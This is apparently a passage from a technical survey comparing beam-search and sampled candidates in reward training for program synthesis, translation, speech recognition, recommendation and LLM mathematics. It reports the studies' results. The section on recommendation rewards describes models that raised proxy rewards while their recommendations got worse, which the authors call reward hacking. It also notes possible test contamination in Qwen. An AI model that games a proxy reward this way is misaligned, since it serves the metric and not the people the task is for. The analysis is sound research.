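The effect is easiest to see when many outputs earn the same reward but only a few have the right meaning. In *From Language to Programs*, Guu, Pasupat and colleagues (2017) trained a model to turn instructions into short programs that move objects about. In one example, the instruction is that the man in the yellow hat moves to the left of the woman in blue. The reward is 1 if the program produces the right final arrangement and 0 otherwise. A program that moves the person in the red shirt to position 1 also earns the reward if that happens to be the same man and the right place, but rewarding it teaches the model that "yellow hat" means "red shirt". For each training example, they found an average of at least 1,600 programs that earned the reward, and almost all of them had the wrong meaning.

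Guu and colleagues identify two problems with their baseline method, which takes programs from beam search and raises the probability of those that earn the reward, weighting each by its share of their total probability. First, the search finds only programs that are already probable, which favours short programs because they are usually more probable. A correct program with a low probability stays undiscovered, while incorrect programs that earn the reward by chance become more probable. Second, even if the search found every program, the weighting would still favour those that are already probable. If an incorrect program that earns the reward is 100 times as probable as the correct one, it gets about 99% of the weight, although both earn the same reward.

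To address the first problem, they add randomness to the search. Each time the search fills a place on the beam, it picks a random continuation with probability $\varepsilon$ and the most probable remaining one otherwise. The table gives, for three domains, the percentage of test cases in which the model reached the correct final state after five instructions.

| Search | Beam size | Alchemy | Tangrams | Scene |
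|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary beam | 32 | 23.2 | 0.0 | 20.1 |
| Ordinary beam | 128 | 46.4 | 28.6 | 13.9 |
| Randomised beam, $\varepsilon = 0.15$ | 32 | 48.3 | 34.3 | 33.5 |

The randomised beam did better than an ordinary beam four times as wide. In Scene, widening the ordinary beam even lowered accuracy.

For the second problem, they give all reward-earning programs more equal weight, much as a small $\alpha$ does in minimum risk training. With completely equal weights, accuracy rose from 33.5% to 42.4% in Scene but fell from 34.3% to 23.5% in Tangrams. Equal weights help only until the model's probabilities become a good guide to which program is right, and then they do harm.

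On one training example from Scene, the model trained with the ordinary beam put 0.887 of its probability on a single program that earned the reward by accident. The model trained with randomised search and equal weights spread its probability over several programs that earned the reward, and the two it ranked highest were correct. At test time, the model trained with the ordinary beam referred to people only by their position in the row, never by their clothes.

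Guu and colleagues started from random parameters, so the early beams reflected no knowledge of the task. A model first trained by cross-entropy starts with better candidates, so the bias should be smaller. Guu and colleagues still see an advantage in beam search over sampling, because beam search never repeats a program, even when one program has almost all the probability.

### Pruned items in recommendation

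Recommendation systems start from trained models but still lose good items to pruning. *Spend Search Where It Pays* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies a recommender that identifies each product by three tokens, from a broad category to a specific item. A niche product may have an improbable first token because few customers have bought anything in its branch. Beam search then drops the whole branch at the first step, including any item the customer would have wanted.

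In one of their examples, a customer who had bought a pencil sharpener, postcards, padded envelopes, thank-you stickers and a pen next bought a digital scale. The scale was not among the ten items that beam search returned, six of which shared a first token with something the customer had already bought.

Jiang and colleagues also argue that similar candidates weaken the learning signal in GRPO, which they call advantage compression. Their formal bound shows only that advantages vanish when the rewards are almost identical, because otherwise dividing by the standard deviation restores their scale. The argument is stronger when the group includes an outlier. If three similar items have rewards of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, standardising gives advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22. Adding an unrelated item with a reward of 0 changes these to 0.53, 0.58 and 0.62, so the update reinforces all three almost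 equally.

The V-STAR system trains a small additional network to predict the eventual reward from the first one or two tokens. It starts from a narrow beam, then uses the remaining computation on beginnings with a high predicted reward and an uncertain next token. It also computes advantages among items that share a beginning, so that an outlier elsewhere can't hide their differences. With 64 candidates per customer, the best item in V-STAR's set had an average reward of 0.2475 on a dataset of industrial products, compared with 0.2303 for beam search. On office products the figures were 0.2473 and 0.2321.

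In training with equal computation, value-guided search gave better recommendations than beam search at every budget tested, and on office products it often matched beam search that used three or four times as much computation. In a five-day test on 5% of live traffic on WeChat Channels, a video platform, V-STAR raised the value of sales by 1.23% compared with a system trained with beam search and GRPO.

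The live test changed both the candidates and the advantages, so it can't separate their effects, but the offline results partly can. On industrial products, the strongest earlier system placed the correct item in the top ten in 15.86% of cases. The figure was 15.98% with value-guided candidates and ordinary GRPO, and 16.41% when the new advantages were added. On office products, the corresponding figures were 16.34%, 17.12% and 17.46%. Better candidates therefore account for most of the gain on office products but little of it on industrial ones.

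### What minimum risk training converges to

Random candidates do not remove the bias of minimum risk training, because dividing by the total probability of a small set changes the objective. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, prove this with a model that has three outputs and one parameter $\theta$ between 0 and 0.5:

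| Output | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| a | $\theta$ | 1 |
| b | $2\theta^2$ | 0 |
| c | $1 - \theta - 2\theta^2$ | 0.5 |

The expected reward is $0.5 + 0.5\theta - \theta^2$, which is highest at $\theta = 0.25$. Minimum risk training with two random samples per step instead settles at about $\theta = 0.295$ from any starting point above zero. In this example, the expected reward there is 0.5605, slightly below the maximum of 0.5625.

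A beam of two does worse on the same model. As long as c is more probable than b, the beam holds a and c. Raising $\theta$ then appears only to help, because it shifts weight from c to the better output a. It also makes b more probable, but the search never scores b. At $\theta \approx 0.39$, b overtakes c and replaces it on the beam. Raising $\theta$ further would increase b's share relative to a's, so the update now lowers $\theta$, which hovers around 0.39. The expected reward there is 0.543, and the loss is about ten times as large as with random samples.

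### The dispute over peakiness

Choshen and colleagues also questioned whether the reward explains the improvements reported in translation. They trained a German-to-English model with REINFORCE, using one sample at a time and a reward based on BLEU. Its score rose only from 30.31 to 30.73. When they replaced the reward with a constant 1, which carries no information about quality, the score rose to 30.72.

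Their explanation is peakiness, meaning how much probability the model puts on its most likely tokens. Training with the BLEU reward made the next-token distribution less spread out, lowering its average entropy from 3.45 to 2.82. A constant reward can sharpen a distribution even though the average gradient is zero. Suppose a model gives two outputs probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. With a reward of 1 and a step size of 1, drawing the likelier output raises its logit by 0.1, and drawing the other output lowers that same logit by 0.9. Weighted by how often each output is drawn, these changes average to zero, but nine updates out of ten sharpen the distribution.

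In simulations with a vocabulary of 30,715 tokens, they also found that REINFORCE made the best token the most probable within 100,000 steps only if that token started in second place. When the translation model did not already rank the reference token first, it ranked it fourth or lower about half the time. They concluded that reinforcement learning mostly adjusts choices the model already had nearly right.

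In *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) replied that the earlier experiment left the model little to learn because it gave rewards on the kind of text the model had already trained on. They tested two German-to-English models on transcribed talks. One had already trained on talks, and the other had trained on a different collection of text and had to adapt. The table gives their BLEU scores with greedy decoding.

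| Training | Same domain | New domain |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy model before rewards | 33.49 | 19.74 |
| REINFORCE, constant reward | 33.53 | 19.74 |
| REINFORCE, BLEU reward | 33.84 | 22.34 |
| REINFORCE, BLEU reward and average-reward baseline | 34.20 | 24.31 |
| Minimum risk training, five samples | 34.52 | 26.98 |

In the new domain, the constant reward at first made the translations worse. With a learning rate ten times smaller, it improved them by only 0.09 BLEU on average. It sharpened the model more than any other method in the table, more than doubling the average probability of the most likely token, so sharpening alone did not improve the translations. With the BLEU reward, minimum risk training came close to the 28.25 BLEU that the model reached when trained directly on human translations of the talks.

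Kiegeland and Kreutzer also varied peakiness by changing the sampling temperature. On familiar text, a temperature of 1.2 led to much less sharpening than the standard setting and slightly better BLEU (33.88 against 33.84). In the new domain, a lower temperature led to both more sharpening and better translations, so the two are harder to separate. Higher temperatures also moved more reference tokens out of the lowest ranks, which suggests that these tokens rose slowly in the earlier simulations partly because there was too little exploration.

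The two papers agree that training with rewards helps little when the model has already been trained on text from the same domain. They disagree about whether a constant reward can explain the gains, but the results on new domains suggest it is unlikely to explain them in general.

Both papers sampled their candidates, so their figures do not apply directly to beams. The concern about exploration still applies, and Choshen and colleagues note that beam search explores less than sampling. Raising the temperature does not help with a beam of complete outputs ranked by the model's own probabilities. With a constant reward and no baseline, every training step would move probability into the beam, so the model's distribution would sharpen systematically, whereas with sampling it sharpens by chance. Subtracting the beam's mean reward prevents this.

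### Uninformative rewards in language models

The same question came up again in 2025, when researchers found that some language models got better at mathematics after training on random rewards. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic grading, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely vanished on a newer set of competition problems.

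One explanation is that Qwen had seen the test questions. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) replicated the gains for Qwen2.5-Math-7B but found only marginal gains for its instruction-tuned version. It adds that a mismatch in how the test presented the questions probably made the base model's starting accuracy look too low, so part of the gain may come from adapting to the format. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

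Another explanation was the clipping in GRPO. Clipping limits the relative change in a token's probability, so a likely token can gain more in absolute terms than an unlikely one, which could favour whatever the model already does. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Exploration vs Exploitation* by switching clipping off. Under random rewards, the entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell with clipping but rose without it, and accuracy often improved when clipping was off. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that it contributed at least 17 times less to the update than the rest did. On harder training problems, the same model's accuracy fluctuated and improved little.

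Chen and colleagues also found gains in a distilled Llama model, and suggest that stronger models benefit because random rewards do them less damage. They define the damage as the total advantage that the correct answers lose, and show that it averages $n(G-n)/G$ when $n$ of $G$ answers are correct. For 16 answers, this is 4 when half are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. But this average equals all the advantage that correct rewards would have given, so the correct answers are left with zero advantage on average. This analysis explains why strong models fluctuate less, but not why their accuracy should rise.

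The most recent evidence suggests that gains from random rewards depend on the state of the model before training. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used newly generated arithmetic problems, which makes memorised answers an unlikely explanation for the gains. They compared two checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, one from the end of general pretraining and one from shortly after the switch to more selective data. Both checkpoints trained on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, in 16 runs each. When the later checkpoint had generated the answers, the earlier checkpoint gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7. When the earlier checkpoint had generated them, the average gains were 0.6 and 4.5 points respectively.

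In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, no run ever scored above 23%. They suggest that training may bring out abilities the model has but does not use reliably, but concede that the model may only be learning a more dependable way of producing answers.

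These gains are easy to overstate because the best run is chosen afterwards by its accuracy. Across the twelve checkpoints from later in training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, with gains above 10 points at only three. This looks more like a random walk that sometimes improves accuracy than a dependable training method. Researchers still disagree about the mechanism, but the experiments rule out sharpening as a sufficient cause, since accuracy has risen while entropy increased and stalled while entropy decreased.

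All of these experiments used sampled answers. The equivalent control for beam candidates is to shuffle the rewards at random among the outputs on each list. A constant reward would be too easy a test for the rules whose coefficients sum to zero, because it leaves the model unchanged. Shuffled rewards keep the spread of values and still change the model at each step, but the changes average to zero for any given list. If a model trained this way improves as much as one trained on the real rewards, the improvement did not come from the reward.

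## Beam search against sampling: what the experiments found

Training on beam candidates instead of random samples removes sampling noise but adds bias, and it isn't clear from theory which affects the trained model more. In direct comparisons, training on beam candidates produced better speech recognisers and recommendation systems than training on random samples, while two translation studies reached opposite conclusions. Beam search has the clearest advantage on tasks with few valid outputs, where random sampling keeps returning the same ones.

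### Speech recognition

In 2017, Prabhavalkar and colleagues compared random sampling with beam search on Google voice searches. They started with speech recognisers that output one character at a time and had already been trained with cross-entropy on about 15 million utterances (12,500 hours of speech). They then trained the recognisers further to reduce word errors, using candidates from one method or the other.

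Training on samples cut the expected number of word errors on held-out speech by about half, and using more samples seemed to help. But the transcripts that beam search returned, which users would see, contained more errors than before. Training on lists of beam-search candidates lowered the word error rate of those transcripts by about 10%, and lists of four worked about as well as longer ones.

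The expected number of errors can fall while the returned transcript gets worse. Suppose a recogniser gives the correct transcript a probability of 0.30, a transcript with one wrong word 0.25, and all other transcripts, which have four errors each, a combined 0.45. The expected number of errors is 2.05, and the most probable transcript is correct. If training changes the probabilities to 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15, the expected number of errors drops to 1.05, but the most probable transcript now has a wrong word. Most of the improvement comes from lowering the probability of bad transcripts that beam search would never have returned.

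Prabhavalkar and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. Beam search uses only the most probable part of the distribution, while sampling also trains the model on improbable outputs. This explains why sampling wastes effort, but not fully why it does harm. In the example, an exact gradient step on independent logits would raise the correct transcript faster than the one with a wrong word, so something else, such as sampling noise or the effect of shared parameters, would have to put the wrong one ahead. The result also conflicts with earlier work by Sak and colleagues, who improved a different type of speech recogniser by training it on samples.

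The table gives word error rates, in per cent, on about 14,800 test utterances before and after training on beam lists. For the last two columns, a large separate language model reranked the transcripts.

| Recogniser | Before | After | Before, reranked | After, reranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processes the audio forwards only | 8.1 | 7.5 | 7.3 | 6.7 |
| Processes the audio in both directions | 7.2 | 6.9 | 6.6 | 6.2 |

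The forwards-only model thereby matched Google's conventional recogniser, which scored 7.5 and 6.7 and relied on a pronunciation dictionary compiled by experts.

### Translation

Edunov and colleagues compared beam-search and sampled candidates on German-to-English translation of transcribed talks, a small task with 160,000 sentence pairs for training. Beam search gave higher BLEU on validation data than sampling at every candidate-set size they tested.

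With 16 beam candidates, minimum risk training raised test BLEU from 32.23 to 32.84, averaged over five runs with a standard deviation of about 0.1. Four other losses that compare candidates in a list gave between 32.55 and 32.71, so the form of the comparison mattered little. Keeping some cross-entropy in the loss had a larger effect. With five candidates, minimum risk training alone raised BLEU from 32.21 to 32.45, while a mixture with 30% cross-entropy reached 32.85.

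Edunov and colleagues also measured how much BLEU fell when the candidate lists were allowed to go out of date. Running a new search each time a sentence came up gave 32.85 BLEU, compared with 32.44 for lists produced once before training. The fixed lists kept only about a third of the improvement, but training on them processed data 26 times as fast. The researchers suggest mixing old and new candidates as a compromise, but did not test this.

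The gains were smaller for stronger models. The same method added 2.75 BLEU to a small recurrent network that started at 23.93. On English-to-French translation with 35.5 million sentence pairs, it added 0.37 to a model that started at 40.58 and 0.20 to one that started at 41.02. The difference between beam search and sampling is therefore likely to be small on strong translation models.

Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018) got the opposite result with strong models in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*. They trained transformers on three large translation tasks, first by cross-entropy and then by REINFORCE with a BLEU reward. The table gives test BLEU, averaged over at least five runs.

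| Training | English–German | English–Chinese | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 27.02 | 34.12 | 24.29 |
| REINFORCE, beam search of width 4 | 27.06 | 34.25 | 24.42 |
| REINFORCE, random samples | 27.22 | 34.46 | 24.70 |

Models trained on random samples scored 0.16 to 0.28 BLEU higher than models trained on beam-search candidates, a difference Wu and colleagues report as statistically significant. The difference is small in absolute terms but large compared with the gains from reward training, which improved on the cross-entropy models by 0.20 to 0.41 BLEU with random samples and by only 0.04 to 0.13 with beam search.

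Wu and colleagues also tried rewarding each token separately. They multiplied each token's gradient by the BLEU of the finished sentence minus the BLEU of the sentence up to that token. The gap between sampling and beam search stayed about the same, at 0.19 to 0.25.

Wu and colleagues conjecture that exploration matters more than accuracy when choosing candidates, because beam search usually produces very similar outputs. Measurements by Ott and colleagues confirm this similarity. But Wu and colleagues did not vary candidate diversity while keeping everything else fixed, so their experiment does not show that diversity caused the difference in results.

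### Recommendation: the problem of duplicates

Two random samples from a translation model are rarely the same sentence. Samples from a recommendation model are more likely to match, because it has far fewer valid outputs and often puts much of its probability on a handful of them. Suppose it gives one item a probability of 0.5 and 20 others 0.025 each. Sixteen random samples then contain fewer than eight different items on average. If the customer's next purchase is equally likely to be any of the 20 less probable items, the samples include it 33% of the time. A beam of 16 includes it 75% of the time, because it returns the most probable item and 15 of the other 20.

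This difference matters for training because the basic reward is 1 for the item the customer chose and 0 for everything else. When that item is missing from the group, every reward is zero and the model learns nothing from that customer.

Developers use constrained beam search to keep nonexistent products from taking up places in the beam. Before training, they build a table of the tokens that can follow each possible beginning of a valid title. At each step, the search looks up the current beginning, sets the probability of every token not listed for it to practically zero, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one.

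Tan and colleagues compared three ways of filling a group of 16 items on a catalogue of 3,685 industrial and scientific products. Their dynamic sampler generates 24 items, keeps the correct one if it is among them, then adds distinct wrong items and uses duplicates only to fill the remaining places. The hit rate in the table is the share of customers whose next item appeared in the model's top ten. NDCG also gives more credit when the item ranks higher.

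| Candidates | Items generated per customer | Hit rate | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 16 | 0.1705 | 0.1220 |
| Dynamic sampling | 24 | 0.1540 | 0.1122 |
| Ordinary sampling | 16 | 0.1447 | 0.1044 |

With 4,533 test cases, each hit rate has a standard error of about half a percentage point, so the choice of test cases probably doesn't explain the 2.6-point gap between beam search and ordinary sampling. The sampled groups became much less diverse as training went on, even with the dynamic sampler.

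Accuracy also rose with each increase in beam size when Tan and colleagues trained with beams of 4, 8, 16 and 32. They attribute the beam's advantage over sampling to the wider range of wrong items it gives the model to learn from. But a beam, which has no duplicates, also finds the right item more often, and the comparison does not separate the two effects.

Kong, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniOneRec*, found the same order among the methods on a system that identifies each product by three codes instead of a title. Each code has 256 possible values, which gives almost 17 million combinations. Nearly all of them match no product, so restricting generation to valid sequences is essential. A beam of 16 gave the most accurate recommendations and needed about two-thirds as many generated candidates as dynamic sampling. The two papers share several authors, nearly identical methods and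 the industrial catalogue, so *MiniOneRec* adds only limited independent support.

Both systems also use the order of the beam in the reward. A wrong item at rank $\rho_i$ on the list receives

$$r_i = -\frac{1/\log(\rho_i + 1)}{\sum_j 1/\log(\rho_j + 1)}$$

where the sum covers all the wrong items, so the penalties add up to −1. In the experiments of Tan and colleagues, this hardly changed the hit rate, which went from 0.1705 to 0.1707, but it raised NDCG from 0.1220 to 0.1256. The penalty improved the order of the recommendations more than their content, as intended.

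The rank penalty also causes updates on lists that lack the right item, which would otherwise produce none. On a list of 16 wrong items, the top one receives a reward of −0.164 and the last one −0.040. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which turns these into advantages of about −3.3 and +0.7. The model therefore shifts probability from wrong items it ranked high to wrong items it ranked low, and the division makes this shift as large as an update from a list that contains the right item. Lists without the right item are probably common, since it was missing from the top ten in 83% of test cases.

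### Recommendation rewards that beam search did not protect

These recommenders still exploited a poor reward when trained on beam candidates. Tan and colleagues tried two substitutes for the exact-match reward that would give the model a signal even when the right item was missing. One was the similarity between the suggested item's text and the right item's text. The other was the score that SASRec, a conventional recommendation model, gave the suggestion.

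| Reward | Hit rate | NDCG |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.1705 | 0.1220 |
| Score from SASRec | 0.0889 | 0.0414 |
| Text similarity | 0.0587 | 0.0394 |

With both substitutes, the reward kept rising while the accuracy of the recommendations fell. A language model trained with SASRec as its reward made worse recommendations than SASRec itself, which had a hit rate of 0.1088.

Kong and colleagues saw a similar failure when they replaced the rank penalty with SASRec's scores, even though they kept the exact-match reward. Accuracy dropped substantially while the reward kept rising. They suspect reward hacking, meaning that the model raised its reward without improving the recommendations.

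### Using the beam only to compute the reward

*OneRec-Think* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses beam search in a different place. Its model writes out its reasoning about a customer before recommending an item. With an exact-match reward, most attempts would score zero, so GRPO would have few differences in reward to learn from.

For each piece of reasoning, the researchers run a beam search over items and compare every result with the item the customer chose next. The reward is the largest number of matching tokens in any result. If the right item has the tokens 12, 7 and 90, and the beam contains 12-7-33 and 12-40-51, the reward is 2 because the first result matches two tokens. A piece of reasoning can therefore earn a partial reward even when the beam doesn't contain the right item.

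The beam determines the reward, but the reasoning texts that GRPO compares are still random samples, so the usual argument for subtracting a baseline applies to them. Liu and colleagues introduced the reward because non-zero rewards were scarce. They add that it makes training consistent with use, because the finished model also finds items by beam search. One drawback is that the reward ignores where in the beam the best match appears, so reasoning gets the same reward whether it puts the right item first or last.

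On a dataset of beauty products, adding reasoning raised the share of customers whose next item appeared in the top ten from 7.35% to 7.91%. In a week-long live test on the video platform Kuaishou, the complete system increased the time people spent in the app by 0.159%. Liu and colleagues changed several components at once in both cases, so these gains can't be credited to the beam reward.

### Symbolic mathematics: a few uncertain symbols

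Decomposing polynomials is another task with few correct outputs among a huge number of possible ones. The model of Lee and colleagues usually gets the structure of the answer right and guesses the signs. Suppose the model is sure of everything in an answer except five signs, each equally likely to be plus or minus. A beam of 32 contains all 32 combinations, including the correct one, while 32 random samples would contain the correct one only 64% of the time because of duplicates. If the structure is wrong, however, all 32 beam candidates may share the mistake.

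Beam search was essential for using the model even before reward training. On one version of the task, the greedy output was correct in 11% of cases, while a beam of 30 contained the correct answer in 69%. A wide beam is useful here because a computer can check each candidate by expanding it and comparing the result with the original polynomial. Reward training was meant to move correct answers up the list so that a narrower beam, which takes less compute, would find them.

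Lee and colleagues trained on only 200 problems, with 32 candidates each. The table shows the relative improvement in accuracy, averaged over beam widths, for three model sizes. Size here means the length of the vector that represents each token.

| Model size | Right-or-wrong reward | Reward that also falls with rank |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 34.0% | 46.6% |
| 512 | 17.8% | 28.4% |
| 768 | 12.4% | 30.2% |

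Multiplying the reward by a factor that falls with rank helped at every model size, and more than doubled the gain for the largest model. This is a little surprising, because the factor weakens the update when the only correct answer ranks near the bottom. It may have helped because many polynomials have several correct decompositions, which differ in the order of the inner polynomials. Lee and colleagues did not test this explanation.

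After training, the smallest model reached 26.0% accuracy with a beam of 16, about the same as the 26.1% it reached with a beam of 30 before training. On average, the beam could be 39% narrower for the smallest model, 22% for the middle one and 27% for the largest. Lee and colleagues estimate a reduction of about 75% in computation in the smallest model's best case, assuming that computation grows with the square of the beam width. The number of network runs grows only in proportion to the width, so the practical reduction may be closer to half.

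These results show that training on beam candidates works for this task. The experiments compare the trained models only with the original models and with each other, so they do not establish whether training on beam candidates works better than training on random samples.

### Adding one beam candidate to a group of samples

A training group can also combine random samples with beam-search output. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to produce outputs that follow a formal grammar, such as a list of names in a fixed format. Each group held three random samples and the most probable output from a beam search. The baseline was the leave-one-out mean.

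The reward needs no reference answers. It combines the probability the original model assigns to the output with the probability that the same model could reconstruct the input from that output. The first part favours plausible outputs, and the second penalises outputs that leave out information.

The table shows how the beam width used in training affected a one-billion-parameter model. Glosses are written words that stand for signs in a sign language. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the tests used greedy decoding.

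| Beam width in training | English to glosses (BLEU) | Classifying abstracts (F1) | Finding names (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 0.342 | 0.384 | 0.435 |
| 3 | 0.570 | 0.394 | 0.578 |
| 5 | 0.558 | 0.412 | 0.587 |
| 10 | 0.470 | 0.402 | 0.584 |

Widening the beam from 3 to 10 lowered the gloss score by 0.100, although the change affected only one candidate in four. Scores on the other two tasks improved slightly. Tuccio and colleagues suggest that too much search can shift the candidates in ways that harm performance on some tasks.

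One of their examples suggests how this could happen. In a gloss translation from the untrained model, beam search replaced three content words with the generic gloss "X". The original model gave this output an average log-probability of −1.02 per token, almost as high as the −0.98 for the correct translation, but its BLEU was only 0.11. A wider beam searches more thoroughly for probable outputs, so it may find more of these empty ones, which half of the reward favours. But the other half of the reward was very low for this output, so the combined reward would have discouraged it.

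The size of the drop is also uncertain. Tuccio and colleagues trained each configuration once and tested it on ten random selections of test data, so the standard deviation of 0.014 for the gloss scores leaves out the variation between training runs, which can be large in reinforcement learning. The experiments with different group sizes and beam widths all included a beam candidate, so they don't show how much that candidate contributed. Raising the number of random samples from three to nine improved the gloss score modestly, from 0.570 to 0.589.

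### Why the results disagree

The direct comparisons differ in more than their candidates. The table lists the main differences in how they trained.

| Study | Task | Update rule | Cross-entropy in the loss | Better candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prabhavalkar and colleagues | Speech | Beam: renormalised; samples: REINFORCE with mean baseline | Yes | Beam |
| Edunov and colleagues | Translation | Renormalised | Yes | Beam |
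| Wu and colleagues | Translation | REINFORCE without a baseline | No | Samples |
| Tan and colleagues | Recommendation | GRPO | No | Beam |
| Kong and colleagues | Recommendation | GRPO | No | Beam |

Training on random samples doesn't generally harm a model that decodes with a beam. Wu and colleagues tested their models with beam search of width 6, and training on random samples still gave better results than training on beam candidates. In *GrammarRL*, training groups that were three-quarters random samples raised the gloss score under beam decoding from 0.390 to 0.541. The speech and recommendation results do fit the idea that training works best when it matches the way the model will be used, which would favour beam candidates for a system that decodes with a beam. A mismatch between training and decoding may have contributed to the failure in speech recognition, but it can't explain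 all the results.

A beam loses little when a few outputs hold most of the probability. Prabhavalkar and colleagues assumed that this was true of speech, where a clear recording usually has only a few plausible transcripts. This could reasonably explain why four candidates worked well, but they did not measure how much probability those candidates held.

Concentration explains less of the disagreement in translation. Wu and colleagues believe their models' distributions were highly concentrated, because adding a learned baseline to training on samples changed BLEU by no more than 0.04. If so, the beam should have been a good substitute for the full distribution, yet it did worse than sampling. Strong concentration is also unlikely because Ott and colleagues measured low coverage on another translation model.

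Edunov and colleagues found some evidence against the idea that beam training needs a concentrated model. They began reward training from two cross-entropy models, one of which used label smoothing, which discourages very confident predictions. Beam training added 0.64 BLEU to the smoothed model and 0.33 to the other. They believe that a less sharply peaked distribution is a better starting point. The smoothed model was also slightly better to begin with, so its flatter distribution may not be the only reason for its larger gain.

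The number of valid outputs is the best-supported explanation, at least for recommendation. Tan and colleagues measured the loss of diversity in sampled groups, and accuracy rose with the share of distinct items in the group, from ordinary sampling to dynamic sampling to beam search. It is still unclear whether beam search's advantage comes from having distinct candidates or the most probable ones. Sampling without replacement could separate the two, because it returns distinct items but still chooses them at random, but neither recommendation paper includes it in its comparisons.

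Duplicate samples can't explain the results in translation, where random samples are rarely identical. They may matter in speech recognition, where short voice searches have few plausible transcripts, but Prabhavalkar and colleagues do not report how often their samples repeated.

The two translation studies used beam candidates differently. Edunov and colleagues compared up to 16 candidates with one another, so a candidate gained probability only if it scored better than the rest of its list. Wu and colleagues used a REINFORCE objective that scored one output per sentence and subtracted no baseline.

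The missing baseline only adds noise when outputs are sampled at random, but it changes what the model learns when they come from a beam. In the five-output example, the top output on the beam is A, with a reward of 0.5. If A is chosen, the update raises its logit by 0.30 and lowers all the others. Because A's reward is below the average of 0.519, a small step in this direction slightly lowers the expected reward. The model mostly becomes more confident in what it would have produced anyway, which would explain why the beam improved BLEU so little.

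Wu and colleagues tested a baseline only with random samples, where it does not change the average update, so the test can't show whether a baseline would have helped training on beam candidates. They also compared the beam with sampling without cross-entropy in the loss, whereas both studies that favoured the beam on speech and translation included some. Cross-entropy pulls the model towards the reference translations, so it could limit the drift towards outputs the model already rates as most probable. When Wu and colleagues later added 30% cross-entropy to training on samples, BLEU rose by another 0.16 to 0.32, but they did not repeat the comparison with the beam.

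This account fits all five comparisons, since beam search did better in every study that compared several candidates for the same input. It also fits the route-finding experiment of Kool and colleagues, where minimum risk training on ordinary beam candidates did about as well as an unbiased method. But it remains a conjecture, because none of these studies varied the candidates and the update rule independently. Even the speech comparison changed both, because the beam version renormalised the probabilities and the sampling version did not. A direct test would be to train the translation models of Wu and colleagues on all four beam candidates, with the mean reward as the baseline.

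## Keeping only the candidates with the highest reward

Beam search picks its candidates by probability, before anyone has scored them. A developer can also pick candidates by reward, after scoring, and train only on the winners:

1. Generate $n$ outputs for an input, usually by random sampling.
2. Compute the reward of each output.
3. Keep the $k$ outputs with the highest rewards and discard the rest.
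4. Update the model on those $k$.

In the five-output example, choosing two outputs by probability keeps A and B, while scoring all five and choosing two by reward keeps D and B. Selecting by reward therefore reinforces D, the overrated output that beam search happens to miss.

Selection also changes the effect of a mean-reward baseline. The mean reward of D and B is 0.75. If that is the baseline, B has an advantage of −0.15, so the update lowers B's probability even though its reward of 0.6 is above the model's average of 0.519. The baseline therefore needs to account for how the candidates were selected.

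### The upper tail as an objective

Keeping a fixed top fraction $\varepsilon$ of the samples aims at the upper tail of the reward distribution instead of its mean. Let $q$ be the reward that only a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the model's outputs exceed. The objective is the average reward above that threshold:

$$J_\varepsilon(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(y) \mid r(y) \ge q\,\big] = q + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(r(y) - q,\ 0)\big]$$

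The threshold depends on the parameters, which seems to complicate the gradient. But raising $q$ by a small amount $\delta$ adds $\delta$ to the first term and takes $\delta$ from the second, because a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the outputs lies above the threshold and each loses $\delta/\varepsilon$. The two effects cancel, and the gradient is

$$\nabla J_\varepsilon(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,(r(y) - q)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x) \mid r(y) \ge q\,\big]$$

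Petersen, Mundhenk and colleagues (2019), in *Deep symbolic regression*, call this the risk-seeking policy gradient. They estimate it by sampling a batch, setting the threshold $q$ from the batch's rewards and averaging over the samples that reach it. The baseline $q$ is now part of the objective, because replacing it with another value $b$ would add $(q - b)$ times the kept samples' average log-probability gradient, which, as with a beam list, generally isn't zero. With $q$ as the baseline, no kept sample has a negative coefficient.

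Petersen and colleagues used the method to search for a formula that fits a set of data points. A network writes the formula symbol by symbol, and the reward falls as the formula's error grows. Only the best formula found in a run matters, not the average quality of the samples. They tested 12 known formulas with 100 runs each, and a run succeeded only if it recovered the exact formula. The risk-seeking gradient succeeded in 83.6% of runs, and the standard gradient with the same network in 46.7%. On the sum of the first six powers of $x$, the success rates were 100% and 1%.

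On the formula $\sqrt{x}$, the risk-seeking gradient ended with a lower mean reward over all samples than the standard gradient, but its top samples were better and it recovered the formula far more often (96% against 5%). It also uses only a small share of the samples it generates. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, a batch of 1,000 samples leaves 50 for the update.

Petersen and colleagues also added random noise to the rewards and found that recovery stayed stable. This is weak evidence about imperfect proxies, because their noise simulated a random reward, and a formula that scored well by luck would probably score worse when sampled again. A proxy usually makes the same error every time it scores the same output, so repeated sampling doesn't average the error out.

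### Fine-tuning on the single best output

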